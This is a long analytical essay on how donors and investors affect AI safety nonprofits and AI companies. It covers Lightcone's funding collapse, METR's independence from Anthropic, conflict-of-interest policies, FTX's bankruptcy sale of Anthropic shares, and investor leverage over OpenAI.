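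This request is fair, but publishing a list of exclusions could offend people and create the bad press the donor wants to avoid. Answering direct questions privately would give grantees most of the benefit. An exit grant would also help them. Suppose the $5 million organization in the earlier examples lost the funder that provides 70% of its income. Its $2 million in reserves would last just under seven months. A final grant of $1.75 million, half a year's support from that funder, would extend that to almost 13 months, and a donor that is still rich can easily afford it.

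### What happened to Lightcone

Lightcone had three main funders: the FTX Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. FTX failed and its estate later sued Lightcone, and Good Ventures stopped accepting Open Philanthropy's recommendations to fund it, so only the Survival and Flourishing Fund remained. By its own account, Lightcone went from about $8 million a year to about $3 million, a fall of just over 60%, which is about the same as in the earlier stress test.

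Lightcone dates the fall to 2023, before Good Ventures made its announcement, so FTX's collapse probably explains more of the fall than Good Ventures' withdrawal does. The withdrawal helps explain why Lightcone did not recover. The earlier funding boom had also left Lightcone with high fixed costs. FTX had encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively, and Lightcone bought a hotel property in Berkeley for $16.5 million and spent about $6 million on renovations. It now pays about $1 million a year in mortgage interest.

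Individual donors kept Lightcone Infrastructure going. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and Jed McCaleb, another cryptocurrency founder, gave $1 million each in 2023. At the end of 2025 Lightcone appealed for about $2 million to get through the next year, and expected to shut down and start selling the property if it raised less than $1.4 million. It wrote that many of its former institutional funders still considered it cost-effective but faced "political or institutional constraints". An organization asking for money has reason to describe its former funders' opinions this way, and few of those funders have published their own accounts.

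Lightcone's property is now both a burden and a protection. In 2025 it cost about $3.6 million to run, including interest, and earned about $3.2 million from conferences and other clients, who do not care what Moskovitz's critics think of LessWrong. But that income could not support LessWrong, and Lightcone still spent $3.1 million in donations that year.

### How grantees censor themselves

Self-censorship is hard to study because reports that were never written leave no public record. Even a small chance of losing a large grant can cause it. Suppose a director is considering a $200,000 project and thinks there is a 10% chance that it would cost the organization a $3.5 million grant. The expected loss is $350,000, which is more than the project costs. The director drops the project, although the donor would probably not have minded, and the donor never learns that it was considered.

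A dominant funder restricts a nonprofit's work more when the funder's boundaries are vague. If Good Ventures had published a precise definition of rationality community building, a group could have stayed just outside it. Since even Lightcone did not know exactly what was excluded, a cautious group would avoid anything close to it, including work that the donor might have welcomed. A director can reduce the problem by describing a doubtful project to the donor and asking for a written answer. The board can also survey staff anonymously once a year about which topics they have avoided because of a funder.

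Bias from how donors choose grantees is harder to detect than bias from grantees' fear of losing funding. Donors fund people whose views they find convincing, so groups that share a donor's outlook grow and others shrink. Even if everyone says exactly what they think, the field will lean toward the opinions of its largest donor.

### Can evaluators judge a company that their donors own?

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

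Several critics say that METR is not independent. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" paid the evaluators. Bass goes further, claiming that METR depends financially on Good Ventures' Anthropic stock and is effectively on Anthropic's payroll.

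The public record supports only part of this. METR says it has accepted no funding from AI companies, though it makes heavy use of free access to their models. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Its list of supporters includes the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the British government's AI Security Institute. The list names neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures, but it ends with "many others" and includes funds that pool several donors' money. Good Ventures may therefore have supported METR indirectly, but the list doesn't show the dependence that Bass claims.

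The link to Jaan Tallinn is better documented. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic and has said that his policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* records a 2025 grant of $548,000 from Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, including a $428,000 matching pledge. METR also had a personal link to Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures' main adviser. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky was an unpaid adviser to METR but is no longer affiliated with it, according to METR's *Holden Karnofsky*.

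Moskovitz and Tuna have answered such concerns by transferring their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit. Bak-Coleman expected this reply and objects that his argument is about the structure, not anyone's intentions. The transfer removes the couple's personal gain, but grants may still depend on Anthropic's share price.

Stan calls independent scrutiny "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". That is a reasonable description of the field's total budget, but a poor guide to what one evaluator gains by softening one report. Suppose an evaluator gets $1 million of its $10 million budget from a donor who holds half their wealth in Anthropic shares. If a harsh report lowers the share price by 5%, the donor loses 2.5% of their wealth, and a proportional cut in giving would cost the evaluator $25,000. If the donor took offense and stopped giving, the evaluator would lose the full $1 million. The donor's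 feelings about Anthropic therefore matter far more to the evaluator's funding than the donor's portfolio does, although owning the shares may well affect those feelings.

### What METR has said about Anthropic

METR's published work is the best available test of whether its donors' money has made it lenient. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR thought a survey of staff who used the model provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how Anthropic framed it.

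In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the next report, from August. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. One disagreement, described in Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), concerned Anthropic's public statement that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

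These findings are evidence that METR can criticize Anthropic, but some are stronger evidence than others. METR's companion assessment found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. This alarms people who fear rapid AI progress, but it would please many investors, and METR published it two weeks before Anthropic listed its shares. METR's criticism of Anthropic's reasoning in May and its wording in November is stronger evidence, because no company benefits from a reputation for weak arguments or misleading numbers. A better test would be a finding that cost Anthropic money, such as a conclusion that it should not release a finished model.

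Bass's theory is hard to test because no result that METR could publish would count against it. In his account, reassuring findings protect Anthropic's share price, while alarming ones feed a cycle of fear that brings the safety movement more money and Anthropic more favorable regulation.

### Access, jobs and friendships

Anthropic has more direct power over METR than any donor does, because METR cannot assess the company's internal work unless Anthropic gives it access. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions, and indicate which findings depended on the redacted evidence, but readers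 cannot check its reasoning.

An earlier arrangement gave Anthropic even more control. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that the company could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But even an unused veto can influence a review, since reviewers may avoid writing what they expect the company to block.

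Job prospects can also influence evaluators. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that, according to METR's disclosures, one of its evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic during the November assessment. METR followed AEF-1, an independence standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations. The question on its checklist is whether staff work for the company while evaluating it, so the correct answer was "No". By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. A possible job offer from the company under review could easily matter more to an individual evaluator than who donates to METR.

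Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, compares METR with a financial auditor. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its shared research center also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that many METR staff would fail the independence rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. His more important objection is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. An evaluator with neutral donors and no friends in the industry would have the same problem.

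### Political attacks on funders

Opponents of AI regulation have used the AI safety field's funding to discredit it. In November 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to President Trump, attacked AI safety groups over who funds them. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) made a similar case in the *Washington Examiner* in September 2026. Bass's post that month called for a congressional investigation and included the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI, in what he calls the "Anthropic Network".

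Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the AI safety movement, has published a map of its funding that adds up to $2.9 billion, including both money donors have already given and money they are only projected to give. Counting projected money can greatly increase a total. For example, adding the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety in 2026 to its $519 million for 2024 and 2025 almost triples the figure. Projected money is relevant to how influential the movement may become, but it cannot have paid for anything the movement has already said.

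The attacks work because many of the funding links are real. Investors in Anthropic fund groups that call for stricter rules on AI, and readers can reasonably want to know that. But a link does not show that the donor chose the group's position or that the position is wrong. Before Anthropic existed, many of the groups already believed that AI was dangerous. The people making the attacks also have interests of their own, which readers should weigh in the same way.

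An attack on a nonprofit can hurt it by swaying only its donors. If Lightcone is right about why Good Ventures withdrew, critics can weaken a group by making it embarrassing to support, without refuting its research.

### Disclosure and recusal

Disclosing funding sources takes little effort and makes attacks less effective, because critics can't expose what a group has already published. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, is a useful model. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that it received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It took nothing directly from AI companies. METR is stricter and now refuses donations from AI company employees. Its founder, Beth Barnes, described an older rule in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that allowed these donations if the donors were not senior decision-makers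 and supplied less than half of METR's funding. Under the present ban, METR can't accept much of the new money that Anthropic's staff have pledged.

| Source of support | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies' money | Has accepted none | Allowed with limits, none in 2025 |
| Gifts from AI company employees | Refuses | Accepts, 38% of 2025 revenue |
| Free use of models or computing | Accepts | May accept, with disclosure |
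| Gifts from outside investors in AI companies | Accepts, as with Tallinn's grant | Not counted in the 38% |

The last row shows the main gap in Transluce's figures. Its policy counts a donor as a developer employee only if they worked for the company when they gave the money. A former Anthropic employee with $50 million in shares would not count, and neither would Tallinn or Moskovitz. Bak-Coleman finds the same gap in AEF-1, which does not require evaluators to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies. An evaluator could close most of this gap by asking every donor who provides more than some share of its income, perhaps 5%, whether they hold a large stake in an AI company, and publishing the answers.

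Disclosing a conflict of interest warns readers about it but leaves it in place, while recusal removes the affected person from the work. At a minimum, Transluce recuses anyone who works for an AI developer, or has a significant financial interest in one (including through a spouse or dependent), from evaluating that developer's systems. Evaluators should also recuse anyone who has worked for the developer in the last few years or is discussing a job there.

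A conflict-of-interest policy should also cover ties to competitors of the company being assessed. OpenAI named Goodfire, an AI research company, as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026, although OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. As Bak-Coleman notes, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not rule out the arrangement. American heart associations let experts with ties to a competing drug company join a discussion but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect. A small evaluator could use a similar rule, letting a conflicted specialist explain the technical details while someone else writes the conclusions. Recusal cannot solve a conflict that affects the whole organization, such as dependence on a donor who pays most of its budget.

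### Firewalls, more donors and public money

A firewall keeps funders out of decisions their money might influence. Transluce refuses funding that would give a donor editorial control or forbid an area of research. A stronger firewall would also stop donors from seeing findings before publication and have someone other than the lead researcher handle fundraising. Donors can still leave, so firewalls work best with multi-year grants paid up front. Firewalls on the donor's side also have limits, as Good Ventures' withdrawal shows. Professional staff stood between the couple behind Good Ventures and the grantees, but the staff could not keep funding a project once the couple no longer wanted to pay for it.

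A nonprofit with several donors loses less of its income if it offends one of them, but this protects it less if the donors would leave for the same reasons. Two foundations with unrelated fortunes may both drop a group after the same hostile article, and two donors who own AI shares may both cut their giving after the same crash. A director can check for this by asking which headline would upset the most donors and how much of the group's income those donors provide.

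Small donors can rarely influence what a group publishes, but they take a lot of work to recruit. Lightcone's 2025 appeal was almost 15,000 words long. Replacing a $2 million grant with gifts averaging $500 would take 4,000 donors, more than most technical research groups could find, though a group that runs a popular website has a better chance. Even a modest base of small donors can pay for the one or two projects that a major funder would dislike, and that may be the best use of their money.

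Public money reduces dependence on fortunes made in AI. METR already receives some from the British institute and has a small contract with the European AI Office. But a ministry that wants to attract AI companies may not welcome a harsh report about one, and a new government can cancel the program.

Money from AI companies is the easiest funding to raise, but it is also the hardest to defend. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when Anthropic announced it was paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, it admitted that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is big enough to survive losing one client, but the managers responsible for the contract will still want Anthropic to renew it. In a pooled fund, every large AI company would pay a fixed amount and a separate body would choose the evaluators, so no company could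 punish a critical evaluator by withholding payment. A company could still deny an evaluator access unless a law or binding contract guaranteed it.

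## When a company's investor is forced to sell

An investor in an AI company can fail as suddenly as a donor, and its creditors then need a buyer for its stake. This happened to Anthropic after FTX collapsed, but did the company little harm.

### FTX's stake in Anthropic

In October 2021 Bankman-Fried's hedge fund, Alameda, led Anthropic's second funding round with $500 million, according to Huxiu's *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (2026), a Chinese article. Anthropic had about 40 employees and had not yet released Claude. Alameda invested about four times as much as Tallinn, Moskovitz and others had together put into the first round, which raised $124 million five months earlier. Some reports date Alameda's investment to April 2022, when Anthropic announced the second round.

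FTX paid an average of $11.23 each for 44.54 million Anthropic shares, then about 13.6% of the company. Anthropic later issued new shares to other investors, which diluted FTX's stake. By January 2024 the stake was 7.84%, according to the court filing described in cryptonewz's *FTX Seeks to Sell 8% Stake in Anthropic for Sake of 'Shareholders'* (2024).

Prosecutors alleged that the $500 million paid for Anthropic shares came from FTX's customers, Forkast reported. Anthropic could still keep the money, because a company that sells shares in good faith at a fair price has given reasonably equivalent value, which leaves the bankruptcy estate little basis for a clawback.

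When a bankrupt investor has overpaid for a company, its estate may sue the sellers. FTX spent more than $376 million on a Swiss firm that became FTX Europe, and FTX's estate sued the former owners for at least $323.5 million, alleging that Bankman-Fried had massively overpaid. According to ABI's *FTX Gets Bankruptcy Court Approval to Sell Shares in AI Startup Anthropic*, the two main defendants agreed to buy back the unit's assets for $32.7 million. A company that receives an unusually generous offer should therefore keep a record of how the two sides set the price.

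### Why the estate sold

FTX owed money to customers who could not easily use shares in a private company. Distributing the shares among more than a million possible creditors would also have caused trouble for Anthropic, because American companies with more than 2,000 shareholders of record generally have to publish regular financial reports.

The estate could have kept the shares and waited for the price to rise. Bankman-Fried criticized its managers over the sale in a *New York Times* interview in November 2026 (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*). Huxiu estimated that the stake would have been worth more than $30 billion at the price range Anthropic proposed for its listing, over twenty times what the estate received.

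But creditors have good reason to prefer cash. Their claims are capped at roughly what the bankrupt company owes them plus interest, so they bear the losses if the shares fall but may not receive all the gains if they rise. FTX's lawyers had already told the court that they expected to repay customers in full, and keeping the shares would have risked that repayment for gains that might have gone partly to others. Andrew Dietderich, a lawyer for the estate, told the judge that it was "selling everything and putting the money in the bank", according to The Block's *Judge approves FTX plan to sell $1B stake in AI startup Anthropic*.

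### The sale, step by step

Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code lets an estate sell property outside its ordinary business after notice and, if anyone objects, a court hearing. The judge mainly asks whether the estate has a sound business reason to sell, whether it searched properly for buyers, and whether the buyers acted in good faith. Nobody has to show that a buyer supports the company's mission.

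FTX's estate first tried to sell its Anthropic shares in June 2023, but the attempt fell through after months of due diligence stalled, according to a CoinDesk article republished by cryptonewz (2024). The delay turned out to be valuable. That September Amazon announced an investment of as much as $4 billion, and a month later Google agreed to put in as much as $2 billion more, as ABI noted. The second attempt went as follows:

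1. **Motion.** On February 2, 2024, the estate asked the court to approve a set of sale procedures. These would let it sell the shares in several batches and by different methods, without starting again each time.
2. **Hearing.** Some customers objected because they feared losing their rights. The estate agreed to add wording about creditors' rights to the order, and Judge John Dorsey approved it on February 22.
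3. **Bids.** The investment bank Perella Weinberg looked for buyers, and several sovereign wealth funds were reportedly interested, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic founders block Saudi Arabia from buying FTX-owned stake*.
4. **Notice.** On March 22 the estate filed the names of the proposed buyers and the amounts they would pay.
5. **Objections.** Anyone who opposed the deals had until April 1 to tell the court, as Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* reported.

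In sales of this kind, the buyer usually gets the property free of other people's claims, which apply to the proceeds instead. Customers who think the shares belonged to them can argue over that money without holding up the sale.

There were only ten days to object, so a company in Anthropic's position has to raise its concerns much earlier, while the estate is still writing the procedures. The estate has a reason to listen, because selling after the company raises money helps both sides. Outside buyers have a recent price to go by, and the company avoids competing for investors with a seller of its existing shares. The estate told the court that it would sell at "optimal" times following Anthropic's own fundraising, according to Blockworks' *FTX wants to unload $1.4B Anthropic stake*.

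The estate sold everything in two batches, both at about $30 a share.

| Sale | Shares | Proceeds | Largest buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 29.5 million | $884 million | ATIC Third International Investment Company, $500 million |
| A little over two months later | 15 million | $452 million | G Squared, $135 million |
| Total | 44.5 million | $1.336 billion | |

ATIC, which the Abu Dhabi government owns, bought 16,664,167 shares, according to DatacenterDynamics. The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million* reported that the first batch had 24 buyers in all. One was the trading firm Jane Street, Bankman-Fried's first employer, which paid about $100 million. Grigera Naón gives a figure of $1.34 billion for Jane Street, but that is the total for all the buyers. G Squared, a venture capital fund, bought just under a third of the second batch, according to Bitcoinist.

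Grigera Naón also calls these "firesale prices", which is only true in hindsight. At $30 a share, a 7.84% stake implied that Anthropic was worth about $17 billion. That is between the two estimates from the time, $15 billion and $18 billion, in Blockworks' *FTX can sell its Anthropic stake, judge rules*. The sale of LedgerX, another business FTX owned, looks much more like a fire sale, because FTX paid $298 million for it in 2021 and the estate got $50 million.

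The customers whose money FTX had allegedly used got back about 2.7 times the original investment in Anthropic. The proceeds were about ten times what the Future Fund had spent by June 2022, and the estate had nothing comparable to sell from gifts. According to ABI's February 2024 summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report, the rising value of cryptocurrencies and the Anthropic stake had made it less urgent for the estate to claw back money. Anthropic's success may therefore have helped some FTX grantees, though the estate still sued Lightcone in May.

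### Which contract terms survive

Private shares usually come with limits on selling them. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, allows a company to require its approval for a transfer, bar certain kinds of buyer if the bar is reasonable, or keep a right of first refusal, which lets it buy the shares on the terms an outside buyer has offered. A limit generally binds a holder only if it appears on the share certificate or in a notice to the holder, or if the holder knows about it.

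When the investor goes bankrupt, the estate takes over the shares, and most of these limits still apply. The main exception, as with gift agreements, is a term triggered by the bankruptcy itself. Suppose Anthropic's contract had let it buy back FTX's shares at their original price if FTX failed. Using that right in 2024 would have taken $836 million from FTX's customers, and a court would almost certainly have refused to enforce it.

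Courts are less certain to enforce rights of first refusal. A judge has good reason to honor them if the company matches the outside bidder's price and decides quickly, because this does creditors little harm. But some courts have refused to enforce rights that seemed likely to discourage bidders or delay the sale. A court may refuse to enforce an approval right for the same reason if the company uses it to reject every serious buyer. An approval right is easier to defend if the contract lists the grounds for rejection, such as the buyer being a competitor or under sanctions.

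### What say Anthropic had

Anthropic appears to have influenced who bought FTX's shares. On the day the estate filed its list of buyers, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi investors. According to The Block, one of CNBC's anonymous sources said Anthropic's executives had cited national security. CryptoSlate wrote in its headline that the founders "blocked" Saudi Arabia, which suggests a formal veto. The reporting does not establish whether Anthropic used a contractual right or just told the bankers whom it would not accept.

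A later forced sale gives better evidence of a formal right to approve buyers. The hedge fund Situational Awareness lost roughly $30 billion in July 2026 and needed cash overnight. Dina (2026) reports in *Situational Awareness sold its Anthropic stake at a 20% discount* that Anthropic had the right to approve transfers of its private shares, so the fund could not hold an open auction and could only approach firms that already owned Anthropic stock. It offered them a 20% discount and gave them 12 hours to decide. The same right may have applied in 2024, but FTX's estate had months to find acceptable buyers.

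Even so, Anthropic could not freely choose its new investors. It kept out Saudi Arabia, but the largest block of shares went to a company owned by Abu Dhabi's government. If national security was the concern, it is not obvious why Abu Dhabi was acceptable and Saudi Arabia was not, though the two governments have different relations with the United States. Anthropic later dealt with Gulf investors itself, so the forced sale did not bring in a kind of investor it would always have refused.

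ATIC bought only about 37% of FTX's stake, or just under 3% of Anthropic. Press reports during the sale described the shares as non-voting. If they were, the sale could not change who sat on Anthropic's board. Even with voting shares, ATIC would have needed a lot of support from other shareholders to change the board.

### The prosecutors' competing power

A failed investor can lose shares in a criminal case as well as in bankruptcy. Prosecutors can ask for forfeiture, a court order that transfers property connected with a crime to the government. The government's brief in Bankman-Fried's case, republished by HackerNoon as *Court Imposes $10 Billion Forfeiture Judgement on Sam Bankman-Fried*, explains that the court must order the forfeiture of the defendant's own interest in the specific property before other people with claims to it can be heard.

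Prosecutors used this power on another of Bankman-Fried's investments, 56 million shares of the trading app Robinhood worth about $465 million. In January 2023 they were seizing the shares and told the judge that they did not believe the shares belonged to any bankruptcy estate. According to ABI's *DOJ to Seize $465 Million of Robinhood Shares Tied to Bankman-Fried*, FTX, the bankrupt lender BlockFi and liquidators in Antigua were among those with competing interests. Robinhood eventually bought the shares from the government for about $606 million, which let it control where they went but used up a lot of cash.

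Prosecutors do not appear to have sought forfeiture of the Anthropic shares, even though they said that stolen money had paid for them. At the trial they mainly wanted to stop Bankman-Fried from using the shares' rising value in his defense, arguing that it was "immaterial" to whether he had committed fraud, according to Blockworks' *Could FTX’s Anthropic investment recoup lost billions?* If they had claimed the shares, Anthropic might have had to wait for two courts to settle who the seller was. It would also have had to apply its transfer restrictions to the government, whose priorities may differ from those of an estate that wants a quick sale.

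### How it could have gone worse

In the 16 months between FTX's bankruptcy and the first deal to sell its Anthropic shares, its managers would have voted those shares on behalf of creditors, who wanted the highest price and had no stake in Anthropic's safety mission. A 7.84% holding rarely decides an ordinary vote. But investors in a funding round often get a separate vote on major decisions such as a merger, and FTX had led its round. If the contract gave holders of those shares such a vote, FTX's estate could have had a veto despite its small overall holding.

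A falling valuation would probably have hurt Anthropic more than an unfriendly owner would. Suppose a company with 100 million shares wants to raise $300 million by selling new ones. At $10 each, it must issue 30 million, leaving existing owners with 77%. If an estate is selling similar shares at $6, new investors may refuse to pay more. The company must then issue 50 million, leaving existing owners with 67%. The lower price also gives employees paid partly in shares a reason to leave. With few buyers in a weak market, the company would find it harder to turn any away. FTX's estate, however, met strong demand because Amazon and Google had just shown how much they wanted to invest in Anthropic.

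Unpaid installments would have been the most direct danger to Anthropic's budget. If FTX had agreed to pay $125 million a year for four years from October 2021, it would have made two payments before it failed in November 2022. Anthropic would have been short $250 million, twice what it had raised in its first round. It could have filed a claim for breach of contract, but it would have had to wait alongside FTX's other creditors while it needed money to train models.

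### Safeguards and their costs

A forced sale of non-voting shares cannot change a company's board if the shares remain non-voting after the sale. Anthropic's newer non-voting shares, called Class N, may gain votes when sold. According to Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus, they belong mostly to business partners and generally become voting Class A shares when a partner sells to an unaffiliated buyer. A partner forced to sell to such a buyer would therefore usually give it votes that the partner didn't have.

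In November 2026 Anthropic arranged to sell $26 billion of Class N shares to seven technology companies if its listing went ahead (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement*, 2026). The founders' and trustees' special voting shares limit what any new owner of the Class N shares could do with their votes. A company without such protection could keep investors' shares non-voting permanently, but investors would probably pay less for shares that are harder to resell.

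Transfer approval gives the company the most say over who becomes an owner, but the seller bears much of the cost. A 20% discount like the one Situational Awareness offered would have cost FTX's creditors about $267 million. A company with a public mission would be uncomfortable protecting itself at the expense of fraud victims. A short list of excluded buyers, written when the investor first buys the shares, does less damage than an open-ended veto because bidders can tell in advance whether they qualify. The company can also keep a list of investors it would welcome and introduce them to the estate early.

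A right of first refusal lets the seller get full price, but it only helps a company that can pay that price. Buying all of FTX's shares would have cost Anthropic $1.336 billion. In December 2023 it had been trying to raise $750 million, so it would have spent more than that entire round on shares that brought in no new money. The right is much more useful if the company can pass it to a friendly investor. The right still discourages outside bidders, who may spend months on due diligence and then lose the shares to someone who matches their offer. A deadline of about ten days for using the right, and a promise to repay the losing bidder's costs, would reduce that problem.

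Payment in full at closing is legally simple, but the company has to sell all the shares at the current price. If Anthropic had sold FTX only half as many shares in 2021 and the rest at $30 in 2024, it would have raised about $418 million more. It would also have had much less money in the meantime, which a young company may not survive. Very large investors often insist on conditions anyway. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Google is unlikely to go bankrupt, but Anthropic could lose access to that money just when its revenue falls short. A company that accepts installments should issue shares only as each payment arrives and avoid committing to spend money it does not yet have.

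For a young company that depends on one investor, cash at closing and permanently non-voting shares deserve priority because neither requires a bankruptcy judge's approval. Transfer restrictions are also worth adding, but they become much less effective once a company goes public. An estate that holds freely tradable Anthropic shares can now sell them on Nasdaq in small lots without consulting Anthropic about the buyers.

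## How investors gain power over companies with a safety mission

FTX's estate had little influence over Anthropic because it only wanted to sell its shares. A solvent investor can have much more influence, since the company may need more money from that investor next year.

An investor's formal power comes from the company's charter and contracts, which can give it votes, board seats and vetoes over decisions such as a merger. Its practical power comes from the company's need for more funding, computing power and a chance for staff to sell their shares. An investor can have one kind of power without the other. In November 2023, Microsoft had no vote and no seat on OpenAI's board, yet it helped reverse the board's firing of Sam Altman in four days.

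### Musk's departure from OpenAI

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, and its founders announced $1 billion in pledges. Emails that OpenAI published in 2024 show that Elon Musk had suggested the figure and offered to cover whatever the others did not provide. By 2017 its leaders thought they would need billions of dollars for computing, and they discussed setting up a for-profit company. OpenAI says Musk wanted most of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. It also says he withheld money during these talks, so another donor, Reid Hoffman, had to cover salaries.

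Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. Semafor reported in 2023 that he had promised roughly $1 billion over several years and stopped paying after he left. Musk says OpenAI abandoned the charitable purpose he had paid for. *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial* (Swift and Miller, 2026) reports that he donated $38 million, which is less than 4% of the $1 billion OpenAI had announced.

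In 2019 OpenAI created a company under the nonprofit's control that could sell stakes to investors. OpenAI capped investors' profits, with a limit of 100 times the investment for the earliest ones, and anything above the cap would belong to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and had promised about $13 billion in total by early 2023. Musk's withdrawal made the change more urgent, but OpenAI would probably have needed investors anyway, since even the full $1 billion its original donors pledged would have been less than a tenth of what Microsoft promised.

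### The removal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's investors had little formal power. The company's operating agreement advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation", and the nonprofit's board owed them no duty. On November 17, 2023, the board fired Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft found out shortly before the public did.

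Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a license to its technology, so it could offer the staff a place to continue their work. Three days after the board fired Altman, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would lead a new research group there. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned.

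Many employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and nobody could be sure that the sale would go ahead after Altman's removal. That uncertainty could influence employees without any threat from Thrive. Someone who expected to sell $2 million in shares that winter might have been left with stock in a company that had lost its leader and most of its staff.

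Altman returned on November 21, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The share sale went ahead early the next year. Microsoft got a non-voting observer seat on the new board and gave it up in July 2024.

According to an independent review described in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety, led to Altman's firing. The board also explained itself so poorly that even employees with no shares might have signed the letter. The evidence therefore doesn't show that investors defeated a safety decision. The directors had the legal power to remove Altman, but they had no way of keeping the company together afterward and had not secured the support of the staff or of the company that ran its computers.

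### Money that depended on restructuring

After Altman's return, investors began to attach conditions to their funding. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, and the investors could ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years. They wanted ordinary shares without a cap on profits.

The Japanese investment group SoftBank set a harsher condition in March 2025, when it agreed to lead a $40 billion funding round for OpenAI at a $300 billion valuation. SoftBank could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI had not finished restructuring by the end of the year.

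| Payment | Restructuring finished by December 31, 2025 | Not finished |
|---|---|---|
| First, April 2025 | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Second, planned for the end of 2025 | $30 billion | $10 billion |
| Total | $40 billion | $20 billion |

OpenAI reportedly expected revenue of about $12.7 billion in 2025, so the $20 billion at risk was more than a year and a half of sales. If a director wanted stronger protection for the nonprofit, and the lawyers thought negotiating it would raise the chance of missing the deadline by 10 percentage points, the proposal would have an expected cost of $2 billion. That would be true even if SoftBank never objected to the protection or knew about it.

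The condition probably put less pressure on OpenAI as the year went on. In October 2025 employees sold shares at a valuation of $500 billion. At that price, shares that cost $20 billion at the March valuation were worth roughly $33 billion, so SoftBank would have given up a paper gain of about $13 billion by cutting its investment. But OpenAI had to plan its spending in the spring, before it knew its valuation would rise this much.

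The conditions investors placed on their money won them uncapped shares, but they did not get everything OpenAI had offered. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would own shares in the business but no longer control it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, could have gone to court to stop it. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, and SoftBank still paid in full. On the question of control, the attorneys general had more leverage than investors threatening to withhold $20 billion, because a restructuring that the states blocked would have been worth nothing to SoftBank.

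### What the OpenAI Foundation kept

In October 2025, a recapitalization turned OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares and rights to more if the share price rises enough. Microsoft received about 27%. OpenAI also agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right to be offered OpenAI's new computing contracts before other suppliers.

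The Foundation gave up its claim to all profits above the caps, which could have been worth far more than its 26% stake if OpenAI became enormously profitable. In exchange, its formal powers became clearer. Stokel-Walker reports that under an agreement with California's attorney general, the Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business. Its Safety and Security Committee can also stop the release of a model, even one that meets the company's safety thresholds.

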